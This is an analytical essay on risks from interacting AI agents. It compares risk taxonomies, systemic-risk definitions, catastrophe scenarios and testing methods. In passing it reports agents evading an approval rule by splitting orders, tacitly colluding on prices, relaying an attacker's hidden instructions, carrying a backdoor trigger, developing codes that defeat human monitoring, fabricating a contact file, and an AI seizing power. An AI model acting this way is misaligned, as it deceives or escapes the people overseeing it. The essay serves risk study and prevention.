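The expected number of accidents publicly attributed to interactions between different organisations' agents is N × p × r × k, where N is the number of exchanges between those agents, p is the chance that an exchange causes an accident, r is the share of accidents reported publicly, and k is the share of those reports that identify the interaction as the cause. In a hypothetical case, a million exchanges with an accident rate of one in 10,000 would produce 100 accidents. If people reported 5% of them, and a fifth of the reports identified the cause, the public record would contain one accident attributed to an interaction.

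There is good evidence that N has been small. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, July 2025) described organisations as only starting to deploy agents, and left agents run by different organisations to future research. Few public websites have agent cards, which also suggests early adoption. This explanation will weaken as companies connect more agents.

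Under-reporting is likely too, since incident databases rely heavily on the press. Popchanovska and colleagues collected 9,705 entries from three major databases and represented each with one media article. A newspaper might cover a break-in at a well-known company, but it would probably never hear about a shop whose account froze for a weekend. The shop, the supplier and the bank would each know only part of what happened, so even someone willing to report it might not realise that the agents had caused it together. Companies also differ in how much they disclose. AWS has committed to publishing the contributing factors after every major failure, whereas the three chatbot companies left their customers to guess what had gone wrong.

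Poor categories can make reported accidents hard to find. Popchanovska and colleagues sort incidents by the response, such as a lawsuit, an apology or a denial, which doesn't help readers find those caused by interaction. Categories can also include cases that don't belong. *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposed 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, classifies the LiteLLM library as an AI system and its compromise as an AI incident, though no model malfunctioned. The entry is dated August, but the attack happened in March. The entry's AI-generated summary also states the doubtful figure of 434,000 pipelines as fact, omitting CloudSEK's "may".

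Rarity is the hardest explanation to support, because nobody can estimate p from the number of recorded accidents without knowing N, r and k. Experiments show that agents can easily get in each other's way, but researchers usually design them to create conflict. The record is probably short mainly because adoption is still at an early stage, and partly because accidents are under-reported. Some researchers and lawmakers propose mandatory reporting, which would raise r, but estimating p would still require a count of the exchanges that went well.

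## How these risks have been classified

Incident databases would be more useful if they had good categories for accidents between agents. Research groups have proposed several sets of categories since February 2025, but each set sorts accidents by a different feature, so the same accident can get a different label in each. The frozen bank account from the fan example is a good test case. A purchasing agent split one payment into ten, and the bank's fraud checker wrongly flagged the burst of payments as theft.

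### What each classification sorts on

Hammond and colleagues divide the risks into three failure modes (miscoordination, conflict and collusion) based on how far the agents' goals overlap and whether people want the agents to cooperate or compete.

The definitions differ from everyday usage. Strictly, miscoordination occurs only among agents that rank every possible outcome identically, like teammates who care only about whether the team wins. Conflict is any outcome among agents with partly shared goals that could be better for one agent without being worse for another, even if nobody fights. The four research groups that each earned $40 on the shared cluster were in conflict because each could have earned $60.

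The frozen account is also a conflict by that definition, because the purchasing agent and the fraud checker had different goals and both organisations would have been better off if the honest payment had gone through. But Hammond and colleagues also allow the label "miscoordination" when agents have a lot in common without sharing every goal, so a reader could reasonably choose that label instead. The choice matters because Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as AI systems get better at communicating, whereas better systems could make conflict and collusion worse.

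They also list seven risk factors, which are ways for any of these failures to come about.

| Risk factor | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | One agent knows something another doesn't | The bank's fraud checker doesn't know about the supplier's thirty-minute deadline |
| Network effects | Small changes in the agents or their links have large effects on the group | Four applications copy one wrong warfarin dose |
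| Selection pressures | Training, or people's choice of agents, rewards bad behaviour | Sellers keep the pricing agent that earns most, which may be one that has learned not to undercut |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that adapt to each other create feedback loops | Two programs push a textbook's price above $23 million |
| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make promises that others believe | Agents on the cluster can't rely on each other to submit only 10 jobs |
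| Emergent agency | A group gains abilities or goals that its members lack | Agents under test combine their discoveries to get deeper into Hugging Face |
| Multi-agent security | Connections create new openings for attackers | Agents pass on an attacker's hidden instructions |

Some cases have risk factors but no failure mode. Hammond and colleagues list the 2010 flash crash under two risk factors, network effects and destabilising dynamics, but under none of the three failure modes. They explain such gaps by saying that some failures come from incompetence or weak security, not from the agents' goals. The warfarin error is another example, since all four applications had the goal of helping the patient.

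The 2025 report by Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute in Australia classifies the risks by type of fault instead. It lists six failure modes, each with an invented business example.

| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failures | Agents build on one agent's unexpected error | A forecasting agent reads "10.5K" on a chart as "105K", and other agents order materials, book overtime and hire trucks |
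| Communication failures | A message changes meaning on the way | An engineering agent calls a substation "stable", a publicity agent announces that power is back, and the surge in demand causes a second blackout |
| Monoculture collapse | Agents built on similar models share a blind spot | Five fraud-detection agents all miss the same new scheme |
| Conformity bias | Agents reinforce each other's mistake | A panel of agents adopts the first speaker's one-sided marketing plan |
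| Deficient theory of mind | An agent misjudges what others know or will do | One agent orders stock for a craze while another raises the price by 250% and kills demand |
| Mixed motive dynamics | Agents pursue their own targets at the organisation's expense | A stock agent splits orders into $9,999 purchases to avoid an approval rule that a cash-flow agent introduced |

The frozen account closely resembles the last example, but "deficient theory of mind" fits it better than "mixed motive dynamics". The shops' agent wasn't competing with the fraud checker. It failed to foresee how the checker would interpret ten equal payments. Strictly speaking, neither label applies, because this classification covers only agents under one organisation's control, and the frozen account involved three organisations.

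The institute's next report, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), fills that gap. It first sorts risks by who governs the agents. In the first tier, one organisation controls all the agents. In the second, several organisations have agreed on common rules. In the third, agents interact in open environments with no common authority. Within each tier, the report distinguishes miscoordination, the spread of errors or malicious instructions, conflicting incentives, and damage to shared infrastructure.

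*When AI agents interact* (Solomon, 2026) gives the example of a business's agent ordering from a supplier's agent. If the two firms have agreed on how their agents should behave, the order belongs in the second tier. The tier depends on the rules that all the interacting agents share, so if the shops and the supplier had such an agreement but the bank had not joined it, the frozen account would arguably still belong in the third tier. This is the most practical of the classifications because it focuses on who can fix the problem. The supplier could extend its deadline and the bank could change its burst rule, but neither could require the other to make its change.

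*Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) sorts risks mainly by the number of agents. The micro level covers about two to five agents, the meso level covers dozens to hundreds, and the macro level covers failures of a whole system. The frozen account involves three agents, so it should be a micro-level risk. But the closest description is a meso-level risk, "coordination failure", in which agents with complementary roles have inconsistent ideas of the task.

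*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), from Germany's Fraunhofer FOKUS institute, groups 17 risks into seven categories, with no single sorting principle. Two categories are defined by timing. Start-up risks come from early events, and limit risks come from the state a system eventually settles into. Three are defined by subject: communication, coalitions and the management of resources. The exit category contains only one risk, which arises when agents lose trust in a system and leave it. "Complexification" risks combine simpler risks into larger ones.

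### What they were built from and what they leave out

Hammond and colleagues draw on the broadest evidence, including real events, earlier research and a few experiments of their own. They exclude any risk that could arise in much the same way with a single AI system, and say little about the benefits of connecting agents. The 2025 Gradient Institute report draws mainly on research into LLM agents. It leaves out hostile agents, open markets, and how severe a failure would be, since severity depends on the organisation.

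Bisconti and colleagues combined Hammond and colleagues' scheme with MAST, a classification of failures caused by a system's design, by coordination between agents or by poor checking of results. They did no experiments. Darius and colleagues took three of their 17 risks from a theory of how group behaviour emerges, six from published research and eight from two imagined scenarios. Darius and colleagues leave prevention to later work.

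The table matches the categories to the mechanisms as closely as the definitions allow.

| Mechanism | Hammond and colleagues | Reid and colleagues, 2025 | Bisconti and colleagues | Darius and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One application in a changed setting | Outside its scope | None | None | None |
| Errors passed from model to model | Network effects | Cascading reliability failures; communication failures | Semantic drift; cascading reliability loss | Strong coupling |
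| Shared models or data | Network effects | Monoculture collapse | False consensus, in part | No clear match |
| Feedback and imitation | Destabilising dynamics | Conformity bias | False consensus; polarisation; model-data feedback degradation | Herding; echo chambers; initial signal propagation; collective quality deterioration |
| Conflicting goals | Conflict | Mixed motive dynamics | Miscoordination; conflict escalation | Mismanagement of shared resources |
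| Sellers that keep prices high | Collusion | Mixed motive dynamics | Collusion | Tacit collusion |
| A duty that no agent takes on | Miscoordination | Deficient theory of mind | Coordination failure | Inadequate communication |

The first row is nearly empty because all four schemes concern interactions between agents. An organisation that used any of them as a checklist would overlook the risk from a medical assistant that is safe with doctors but unsafe with patients.

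Some categories combine problems that need different remedies. "Network effects", for example, covers both errors that applications pass to each other and flaws that they share. Checks on messages can stop those errors but can't fix the shared flaws.

The same word can also mean different things in different classifications. Bisconti and colleagues use "miscoordination" for agents that each pursue a sensible target and jointly cause harm, as the agents on the cluster did. Hammond and colleagues call that conflict. Two databases, each using one of these schemes, could both show a rise in miscoordination while counting different events.

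Darius and colleagues' categories overlap because a risk's timing and its subject are separate questions. The herding in the simulated music market is both a start-up risk, because later agents repeated early choices, and a limit risk, because the group settled into that pattern. Their entry "lack of system-level safety" covers every bad outcome in a system made of safe agents, so most of the other entries could fit inside it.

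### What "systemic" means

The most explicit definition comes from Bisconti and colleagues. An emergent systemic risk is a collective property that meets three conditions:

- tests of a single model cannot reveal it
- it arises from the structure and dynamics of interaction
- it makes the whole system less safe, reliable or accountable.

The frozen account meets all three. A faulty update that makes a thousand hospitals' applications fail on the same day does not, because testing one copy could reveal the fault and the applications never interact. The definition therefore excludes most correlated failures, which are a central part of systemic risk in finance. It also excludes some of the paper's own entries, such as the micro-level risk of sycophancy, which researchers routinely find by testing one model with one user.

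Darius and colleagues define systemic risk by its consequences. An event qualifies if it significantly impairs a system that combines people and technology, or a large part of that system, or if it threatens serious damage to social values, assets or goods. The hospital update meets this definition, and a thousand frozen accounts might, but a single frozen account does not.

The International AI Safety Report uses the term "systemic risk" more broadly. More than 100 experts wrote the second edition, which came out on 3 February 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. The report divides harms into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. A summary by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *International AI safety report 2026*, gives labour market disruption as its example of a systemic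 risk. Reid and colleagues say the report found that interacting agents add to the risks of agent failures, which people already have fewer chances to stop. This is closer to a malfunction than to labour market disruption, so a reader who looked only under "systemic risks" could miss it.

The EU AI Act of 2024 defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most capable general-purpose models. The risk must also have a significant effect on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. Finally, it must be able to spread widely through the supply chain. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious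 incidents and keep the model secure.

Suppose a heatwave freezes the accounts of a thousand shops, and every purchasing agent, sales agent and fraud checker runs on a small model trained with a tenth of that computing. Thousands of people go unpaid. Yet unless the European Commission has designated one of the models separately, none of them carries systemic risk in the Act's sense, and no provider has a duty under these rules to look for the problem. (Other parts of the Act, or banking law, might still apply.)

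Suppose the purchasing agents run on a model above the threshold. Its provider would have to consider, for example, whether the model could help criminals break into banks. It is less clear whether the provider would have to consider the frozen accounts, because splitting a bill into ten payments takes no advanced capability. The provider also can't see the supplier's deadline or the bank's rules. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, mention events that set off chain reactions across a city or a whole field of activity. But the duties fall on the provider of each model, and the harm here comes from the rules of three applications.

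### Measuring how far a problem has spread

Bisconti and colleagues use the name "Emergent Systemic Risk Horizon" for the point beyond which a group of models becomes unstable even if each one stays aligned. They expect its position to depend on how the agents are connected, how hard their reasoning is to interpret, and how far their goals have drifted apart. They propose four measures but give no number for the horizon, unlike Xie and colleagues, whose threshold compares how fast agents adopt a false claim with how fast they drop it.

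| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Contagion velocity | Time for an error to reach half the agents |
| Misalignment diffusion | Share of agents that adopt a risky behaviour |
| Intent-opacity rate | Share of outputs whose reasons nobody can reconstruct from the logs |
| Goal drift | Difference between the original goals and behaviour after long interaction |

The first two measures are easy to apply. In one of Vaid's networks, cheating spread to 30% of the agents after a few rounds, so misalignment diffusion was 30%. Contagion velocity, despite its name, is the time a behaviour takes to reach half the agents, so a lower value means faster spread. It has no value for those rounds because cheating never spread that far. A tester would need both measures, since contagion velocity would also have no value for a behaviour that quickly reaches 45% of agents and stops.

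The other two measures, the intent-opacity rate and goal drift, are harder to use. An investigator with only the bank's logs could explain why the account froze but not why ten payments arrived, so the rate depends partly on which companies share their records. Goal drift has no formula yet, and two testers could measure it differently. The paper also states that its three dimensions predict the likelihood and form of collective risks, but leaves the experiments that could confirm this to future work.

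### Would two people choose the same label?

A classification is only useful for counting accidents if different people sort them the same way. Researchers often test this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which two people agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 70 of 100 accidents and chance would produce 40 agreements, kappa is (0.7 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

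*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025), which introduced MAST, reports a kappa of 0.88 for agreement between people who labelled the same records of agents' work. That is high, but the labellers had full records of teams of agents working on set tasks. Someone classifying a real accident between companies may have only a short news article. The other classifications don't come with a comparable test.

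Readers would probably disagree about how to classify some accidents under the 2025 scheme. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources, in its own summary of *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), describes an experiment in which one agent asked another to use a contact list that did not exist. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied that it held 93 contacts. The other agents concluded that a real list had been corrupted and dropped their other work to recover it, even though people kept telling them it had never existed. One reader could call this a cascading reliability failure because it began with an invented fact, another a communication failure because of the misleading file name, and a third conformity bias because the whole group came to agree. Readers would not have to choose if an accident could have several labels, but then the category counts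 would no longer add up to the number of accidents.

The researchers acknowledge these limits. Hammond and colleagues call their risk factors "neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive". The first Gradient Institute report says its failure modes and methods are not mature, and the second calls its selection "selective rather than exhaustive". Bisconti and colleagues call their taxonomy "conceptual and preliminary", and Darius and colleagues call their work "only a first step".

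None of these classifications says how likely its categories are. In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues distinguish a failure mode, which is a way a system can fail, from a risk, which also includes the failure's likelihood and the harm it would do. By that standard, all of these classifications list failure modes, not risks. The report attributes this to how little data exists on real failures of agent systems.

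Larger collections don't solve this problem. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) lists more than 1,700 risks taken from published classifications. The repository has a subdomain for multi-agent risks, under AI system safety, failures and limitations. Counting its entries would show how often authors mention a risk, not how often the harm occurs. The repository also sorts risks by cause, which according to the AI Incident Database includes whether a human, an AI or something else was responsible and whether the harm was intended. The frozen account and a chatbot's wrong answer about the distance to a beach would both count as unintended harm by an AI.

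For now, an incident report will be more useful if, besides a label, it records facts such as which applications took part, who controlled each one, the goal of each, what they shared and what passed between them. Researchers could later classify the same incident under any of these schemes, or under a better one.

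## Whether system-level failures could become catastrophic

No known failure involving connected LLM applications has come close to a catastrophe, but researchers describe two ways one could happen. In the fast route, a failure spreads from software into electricity, finance or communications within minutes or hours. In the slow route, many moderate harms weaken institutions over years, until they can't absorb a shock they once could have.

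In this debate, "catastrophe" can mean a very large disaster, such as a national blackout that lasts for weeks. Philosophers often use it to mean an existential catastrophe, which kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. A blackout in 2003 cut off power to almost all of Italy, but engineers restored it within about a day. A failure can therefore spread very widely and still fall far short of an existential catastrophe.

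### From a price signal to a blackout

Darius and colleagues imagined a fast scenario in a smart grid, an electricity network in which software continually adjusts supply and demand. In this grid, some agents run each home's heating, battery and solar panels. Others pool and sell spare electricity from many homes, and others help the national operators forecast demand and prevent overloads. They chose electricity because many agents would react to the same prices, as in finance, and a failure could also leave hospitals without power.

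The scenario starts in the electricity market. A favourable weather forecast leads several trading agents to buy. Other agents and human traders notice the rising price and join in, the trade press reports the trend, and the reports prompt more buying until the bubble bursts. Darius and colleagues cite evidence that people in energy markets herded during oil-price swings and the COVID-19 pandemic. But a market crash doesn't by itself cause a power outage, and the scenario gives little detail on how one would lead to the other.

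Home agents could strain the power grid by reacting to the same price change at the same time. If the electricity price dropped and agents in 300,000 homes each started a 10-kilowatt car charger at once, demand would jump by 3,000 megawatts, the largest sudden imbalance that continental Europe's grid keeps fast reserves to cover. If each charger waited a random number of minutes before starting, demand would rise gradually.

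The rest of the scenario follows a breakdown in coordination among the agents that run the grid. The table lists each link and the evidence Darius and colleagues cite for it.

| Link | Evidence | Experimental support |
|---|---|---|
| Agents do local jobs with no overall coordination | Machine learning can forecast demand and renewable output in small grids | For the agents' abilities, but not for conflict between them |
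| Agents invent their own signals | Trained agents develop codes, and one method cut messages by 30% to 40% without harming voltage stability | Yes |
| People can't interpret the signals, so monitoring fails | Programs that translate such codes make mistakes | For the difficulty of interpreting codes, but not for the failure of monitoring |
| Coordination breaks when conditions change | Learned codes can fail after small changes to the task or team | Yes, outside power grids |
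| An attacker or a fault introduces false signals | Researchers have designed false data that escapes a grid's usual checks | Yes |
| Cooperation collapses | A hidden trigger makes trained agents choose the worst action, and agents in a simulation overuse a shared resource | Yes, in small simulated groups |
| The failure spreads through physical networks | A 2015 cyberattack in Ukraine cut off about 225,000 households, and in Italy in 2003 power and communication failures worsened each other | None with AI agents, but real cases without them |

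None of this evidence covers the whole chain, and evidence for each link shows little about how often it would lead to the next. If each of the six steps between links had a 50% chance of happening, the whole chain would be completed once in 64 times. A real blackout could also skip some links, since false data could mislead a grid's agents even if they had never invented a code.

The parts of the scenario that involve invented codes fit LLM applications poorly. The agents in those experiments mostly learned their codes through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards. LLM agents usually write to each other in ordinary language, which people can read if there isn't too much of it. Darius and colleagues also note that human operators are still central to grid control centres, so much of the scenario depends on agents that are not yet in use there.

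### Harm that builds without a crash

The second scenario from Darius and colleagues describes a failure without a sudden breakdown. A government's agents assess applications for welfare benefits, and citizens' agents apply on their behalf. One government agent rates a man as likely to commit fraud, partly because of his postcode. Other agencies receive the label "high risk" without the reasons for it. Their agents rely on similar data and tend to reach the same verdict, and officials take this agreement as confirmation.

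The label then leads to more inspections, which seem to confirm it. Suppose 2% of claimants cheat in each of two neighbourhoods. If inspectors check 1,000 people in one and 100 in the other, they will find about 20 cheats in the first and two in the second. A program that only counts cases will estimate that the first neighbourhood has ten times as much fraud and send more inspectors there. Some honest people will stop applying to avoid the trouble. The government may mistake this for falling need and cut the budget. Eventually, many citizens and the agents that represent them stop cooperating with the authorities.

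Darius and colleagues know of no multi-agent system that handles welfare today, and they say neither such systems nor these harms are inevitable. They base the scenario on simpler programs. The Dutch government used SyRI, a fraud-detection system, only in poor neighbourhoods, and other agencies could receive its risk reports. Australia's Robodebt scheme wrongly demanded money from welfare recipients, and an official inquiry called it "neither fair nor legal".

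SyRI and Robodebt harmed people for years without a dramatic event that would have forced a response. But a Dutch court stopped SyRI in 2020, and Australia abandoned Robodebt and repaid people. This kind of harm could become catastrophic only if courts, journalists and voters stopped correcting it or corrected it too late.

### Bales's polycrisis argument

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, explains how institutions might lose that ability. A polycrisis is a set of crises that make each other worse. The argument has three premises:

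1. AI will cause several distinct kinds of harm.
2. These harms will interact, so that together they do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone.
3. The combined damage will be large enough to cause or amount to an existential catastrophe.

If all three are true, AI will lead to an existential catastrophe through a polycrisis. Bales argues only that each premise is plausible enough for the conclusion to deserve study, and compares this to NASA planning for failures it doesn't necessarily expect.

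He begins with a world much like today's, but with more capable and more widely used AI. Many people and institutions share power, change is slow enough for people to follow, and there is no AI that pursues a goal without limit, like the one in the thought experiment that turns the whole world into paperclips. He sets aside the familiar story of a sudden AI takeover to see whether catastrophe could start without one.

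The first premise is the easiest to accept. Bales lists cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, new weapons, accidents, unemployment, and the concentration of wealth and power. He described language models' hacking abilities as rudimentary in February 2025, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

A simple example shows how the second premise could be true. Suppose a government can handle ten serious crises a year, and three kinds of harm each cause four. It could handle any one kind alone, but together they cause twelve crises, two more than it can handle. If one of the harms also reduces the government's capacity to six, it can't handle six of the twelve.

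Bales gives four reasons to expect society's capacity to deal with harms to fall. Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest that makes governing harder. Dealing with one harm uses up staff and money needed for the next, as when COVID-19 left British hospitals with little to spare. Rich people can buy protection, such as private healthcare, so they have less reason to fix public problems. Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what has gone wrong.

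Harms can also weaken each other. Bales acknowledges that a dramatic AI accident might lead to careful regulation, which would prevent other harms. He leaves such cases out because he is studying how things could go badly wrong. This is reasonable for that purpose, but it means the paper can't establish whether harms make each other worse on balance.

The third premise is the most speculative, and it has three versions. In the first, a few governments, companies or people gain so much power that nobody can ever take it back. In the second, organisations hand more and more decisions to AI because those that refuse fall behind. The AI systems then compete for narrow interests or pursue targets that are easy to measure, such as economic output, and human wellbeing suffers. In the third, an AI tries to seize power and succeeds because society is already too divided to stop it.

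Most of these harms can occur without any contact between LLM applications. The "interaction" in the second premise is between harms such as unemployment and disinformation, so experiments in which agents copy each other's errors provide little evidence for that premise. The experiments are more relevant to the loss of control to competing systems, where Bales expects interacting AI systems to shape the world with no person in charge.

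A conclusion can be unlikely even when each premise is plausible. If the first premise had a 30% chance of being true, and each of the other two had a 30% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all three were true would be about 3%. These numbers are invented, and Bales doesn't offer any. Even a 3% chance of existential catastrophe would be alarming, which is why he thinks the argument is worth pursuing without proof that its conclusion is likely.

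### Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risk from accumulative risk. In decisive risk, one extremely capable AI causes a sudden disaster. In accumulative risk, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some event triggers an irreversible collapse.

Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake media have made public debate almost impossible, and rival blocs have split the world economy. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents at once. Markets crash, riots spread, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars while governments are too busy with their own emergencies to cooperate. The example combines the slow and fast routes, because years of damage leave the world unable to cope with the blackouts.

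Bales's argument doesn't require a trigger of this kind, since power could concentrate gradually without an identifiable turning point. He also explains more fully how one harm reduces people's ability to respond to another, while Kasirzadeh pays more attention to how failures spread between the economy, politics and the military.

One objection is that many civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that harm can spread worldwide, but much weaker evidence that the harm would be permanent, since no collapse followed.

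Kasirzadeh's theory is also difficult to test. It relies on a threshold beyond which society can no longer recover, but she leaves others to estimate it. A calm decade could mean that the danger is low or that it's still building up. She accepts that researchers need to check models of these feedback effects against history and experiments, and proposes monitoring for early warning signs.

### Whether people would have time to learn

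Narayanan and Kapoor expect a less dramatic future in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They think AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Factories took nearly 40 years to become much more productive with electric power because their owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous, which would give people time to learn from small failures before agents control anything vital.

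People have learned from failures before. After the flash crash of 2010, regulators introduced new automatic trading halts. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) argues more broadly that societies have eventually built new institutions to absorb such upheavals. This history is good evidence about disasters that people survive, but weaker evidence about extinction, because no one would survive to record it.

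The speed of adoption is in dispute. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that AI is spreading much faster than electricity did, but finds no effect yet on the economy as a whole. Some forecasters expect future systems to solve the problems that slow their own adoption. The reply *AI Is Not Normal Technology* accepts that the effects may be gradual at first, but argues that this doesn't make AI continuous with earlier technologies.

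For the fast route, average adoption matters less than adoption in a few critical places. A country could have very few agents in its shops and offices and still be vulnerable if its main grid operators all installed the same agent. Attackers also don't have to wait for widespread adoption. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) agree in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that slow adoption offers no protection against misuse, because a criminal can use a new tool without reorganising a company.

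Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that essay in reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who shares their view of the labour market but considers AI's risks abnormal. Thompson argues that AI develops new abilities that even its developers don't expect, which could justify government limits on what companies release. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that rivals can match the best models within months, so such limits would gain little time unless they became very intrusive.

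### Whether failures would stay local

In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that accidents mostly hurt the country that allowed careless use of AI, which gives its government a reason to prevent them. This argument works for self-driving cars but less well for networks that countries share. For example, Italy's 2003 blackout began when a power line failed in Switzerland.

They allow for exceptions. If a single agent controlled almost every consumer device, for example, its mistakes could destroy data on a catastrophic scale. They also warn that attackers could exploit a weakness in one model across every application that uses it, much as computer worms once spread through Microsoft Windows. They leave military AI out of their analysis, which is one of the three areas through which Kasirzadeh expects failures to spread.

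In response to Kasirzadeh, the essay also argues that inequality, the loss of public trust and the decline of democracy are extremely serious but unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. It objects that her account depends heavily on attackers, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor worry about companies and governments that use AI to pursue their ordinary interests.

The small size of most experiments is another reason for doubt. Many involve only a handful of agents, and even the larger ones leave out most of the people, rivals and regulators who might step in. Adding agents could reduce or increase the risk, since a larger group averages out independent errors but can also spread false claims further. Simulations can show that a mechanism exists, but researchers can't scale up the results to estimate the chance of a national disaster.

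### The case for resilience

Resilience is the ability to keep working through a shock and recover from it. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer building resilience to trying to prevent each possible disaster, because nobody can identify all the risks of AI before people use it. A hospital that regularly practises working on paper can cope with losing its software, whether the cause is a faulty model, a cyberattack or a storm.

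Narayanan and Kapoor group resilience policies into four kinds. The first and broadest protects things that help a society cope with any shock, such as a free press and fair labour markets. The second builds knowledge, for example by funding research and hiring technical experts into government. The third prepares for specific dangers through early warning systems and incident reports. The fourth spreads AI more widely by encouraging competition and openly available models. They expect the first three to help whatever happens, but admit that the fourth could make an extremely capable AI harder to control.

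The main alternative is nonproliferation, which means limiting who can build or obtain powerful AI. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this would encourage a monoculture. Nonproliferation would also fail badly if someone stole a restricted model and nobody had prepared other defences.

The original essay on AI as normal technology presented resilience more as a defence against sudden catastrophes than against diffuse harms. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) says the essay should have made clearer that resilience helps with both. Bales's argument challenges this position most on diffuse harms, because unrest, exhausted institutions and disinformation would damage the abilities that resilience depends on. A government that waits for these harms to appear may therefore find it harder to respond.

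Dependence on AI could weaken resilience too. In *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, an expert on food and water security warns that relying too heavily on any one technique makes people less resilient. The expert recommends using a variety of techniques and crops. Similarly, a hospital will struggle to go back to paper if its younger staff have never used it.

Governments have so far made little of the necessary investment in resilience. In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan describe schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as poorly defended against AI-assisted attacks. Resilience requires many organisations to spend money and cooperate, whereas a president can restrict a few AI companies with one order. Whether societies adapt therefore depends partly on whether they invest in resilience in time.

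### Are some accidents unavoidable?

Perrow would expect some failures however well people prepare, because complexity and tight coupling require opposite kinds of management. Complex systems need people on the spot who are free to investigate and improvise, but tight coupling leaves no time to improvise, so staff have to follow a central plan immediately. Perrow thinks no organisation can fully do both. Backups don't solve the problem, because they add more parts that can interact in unexpected ways.

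In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues at Berkeley began to study organisations that seemed to contradict this. Aircraft carriers and air traffic control handle dangerous, fast-moving work with few serious accidents. The researchers found that these high-reliability organisations could switch management styles. A carrier has a strict hierarchy, but even the most junior sailor on deck can halt flight operations if they see a danger. The organisations also trained constantly, kept backups, put safety ahead of output and studied their near misses.

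In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan compared both theories with the history of American nuclear weapons and found more support for Perrow. In 1968, for example, a bomber carrying nuclear weapons crashed near a missile-warning station in Greenland that it had been monitoring as a backup. If the plane had hit the station and a bomb had exploded, commanders might have mistaken the accident for a Soviet attack. But none of the accidents Sagan studied led to a nuclear explosion, so supporters of high-reliability research can also cite the record as evidence.

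The table compares the conditions behind each theory with the situation of connected LLM applications.

| Condition | Theory | Does it hold for LLM applications? |
|---|---|---|
| Small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw | Perrow | Often, because owners can't see each other's rules |
| There is little time to stop a failure | Perrow | Yes for automatic payments or trading, but usually no for a chatbot |
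| Managers put safety before output | High reliability | At some companies, though competition encourages speed |
| Backups fail independently | High reliability | Only partly, because different models share many mistakes |
| Staff practise constantly | High reliability | Possible within a company, where software makes rehearsals cheap, but harder with other companies' agents |
| Anyone who sees danger can stop the work | High reliability | Possible within a company, but usually nobody has authority over all the connected ones |
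| People learn from near misses | High reliability | Poorly across companies, because few publish them |

Perrow's conditions therefore hold best where different organisations' agents act on each other quickly and automatically. The high-reliability conditions are easiest to meet inside one organisation. Even there, good management may not fully explain a safe record. Nancy Leveson and colleagues argued in 2009 that air traffic control is safe partly because its designers deliberately loosened the coupling, for example by keeping planes far enough apart that controllers have time to correct a mistake.

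In the fan example, the account might still freeze even if the shops, the supplier and the bank each trained their staff very well and studied every near miss. None of them would have rehearsed a heatwave with the other two, and nobody could have paused all three applications at once.

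## Testing whole systems and limiting their failures

The shops, the supplier and the bank could have simulated the heatwave beforehand by connecting test copies of their three applications, supplying pretend money and fans, and then delaying a payment to see what happened. Engineers call this fault injection. Reid and colleagues recommend it for multi-agent systems in their August 2026 report for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

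### How to test a connected system

Testers first need a record of who influenced whom. It should list every message, action and payment, and identify each running copy of an agent, because two copies of the same agent can behave differently. Reid and colleagues suggest also recording what each agent concluded from a message, to help investigators find where a misunderstanding began. Testers can tag a piece of information and keep the tag on it as it passes between agents, so they can trace a wrong figure to its origin. The record should also cover shared files and stock levels.

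The testers then insert a fault that can do no harm outside the test. They might hold a payment for two hours, change an order from 40 to 400, switch off one agent, or make two data sources contradict each other. Testers can learn most easily from one fault at a time, but some tests should combine faults, because a combination of events froze the shops' account.

Next, they measure how many agents acted on the fault, how quickly it spread, whether anything corrected it, and whether any agent did something irreversible. They also need matching runs without the fault, because agents behave differently from run to run and some accounts might be frozen even without it.

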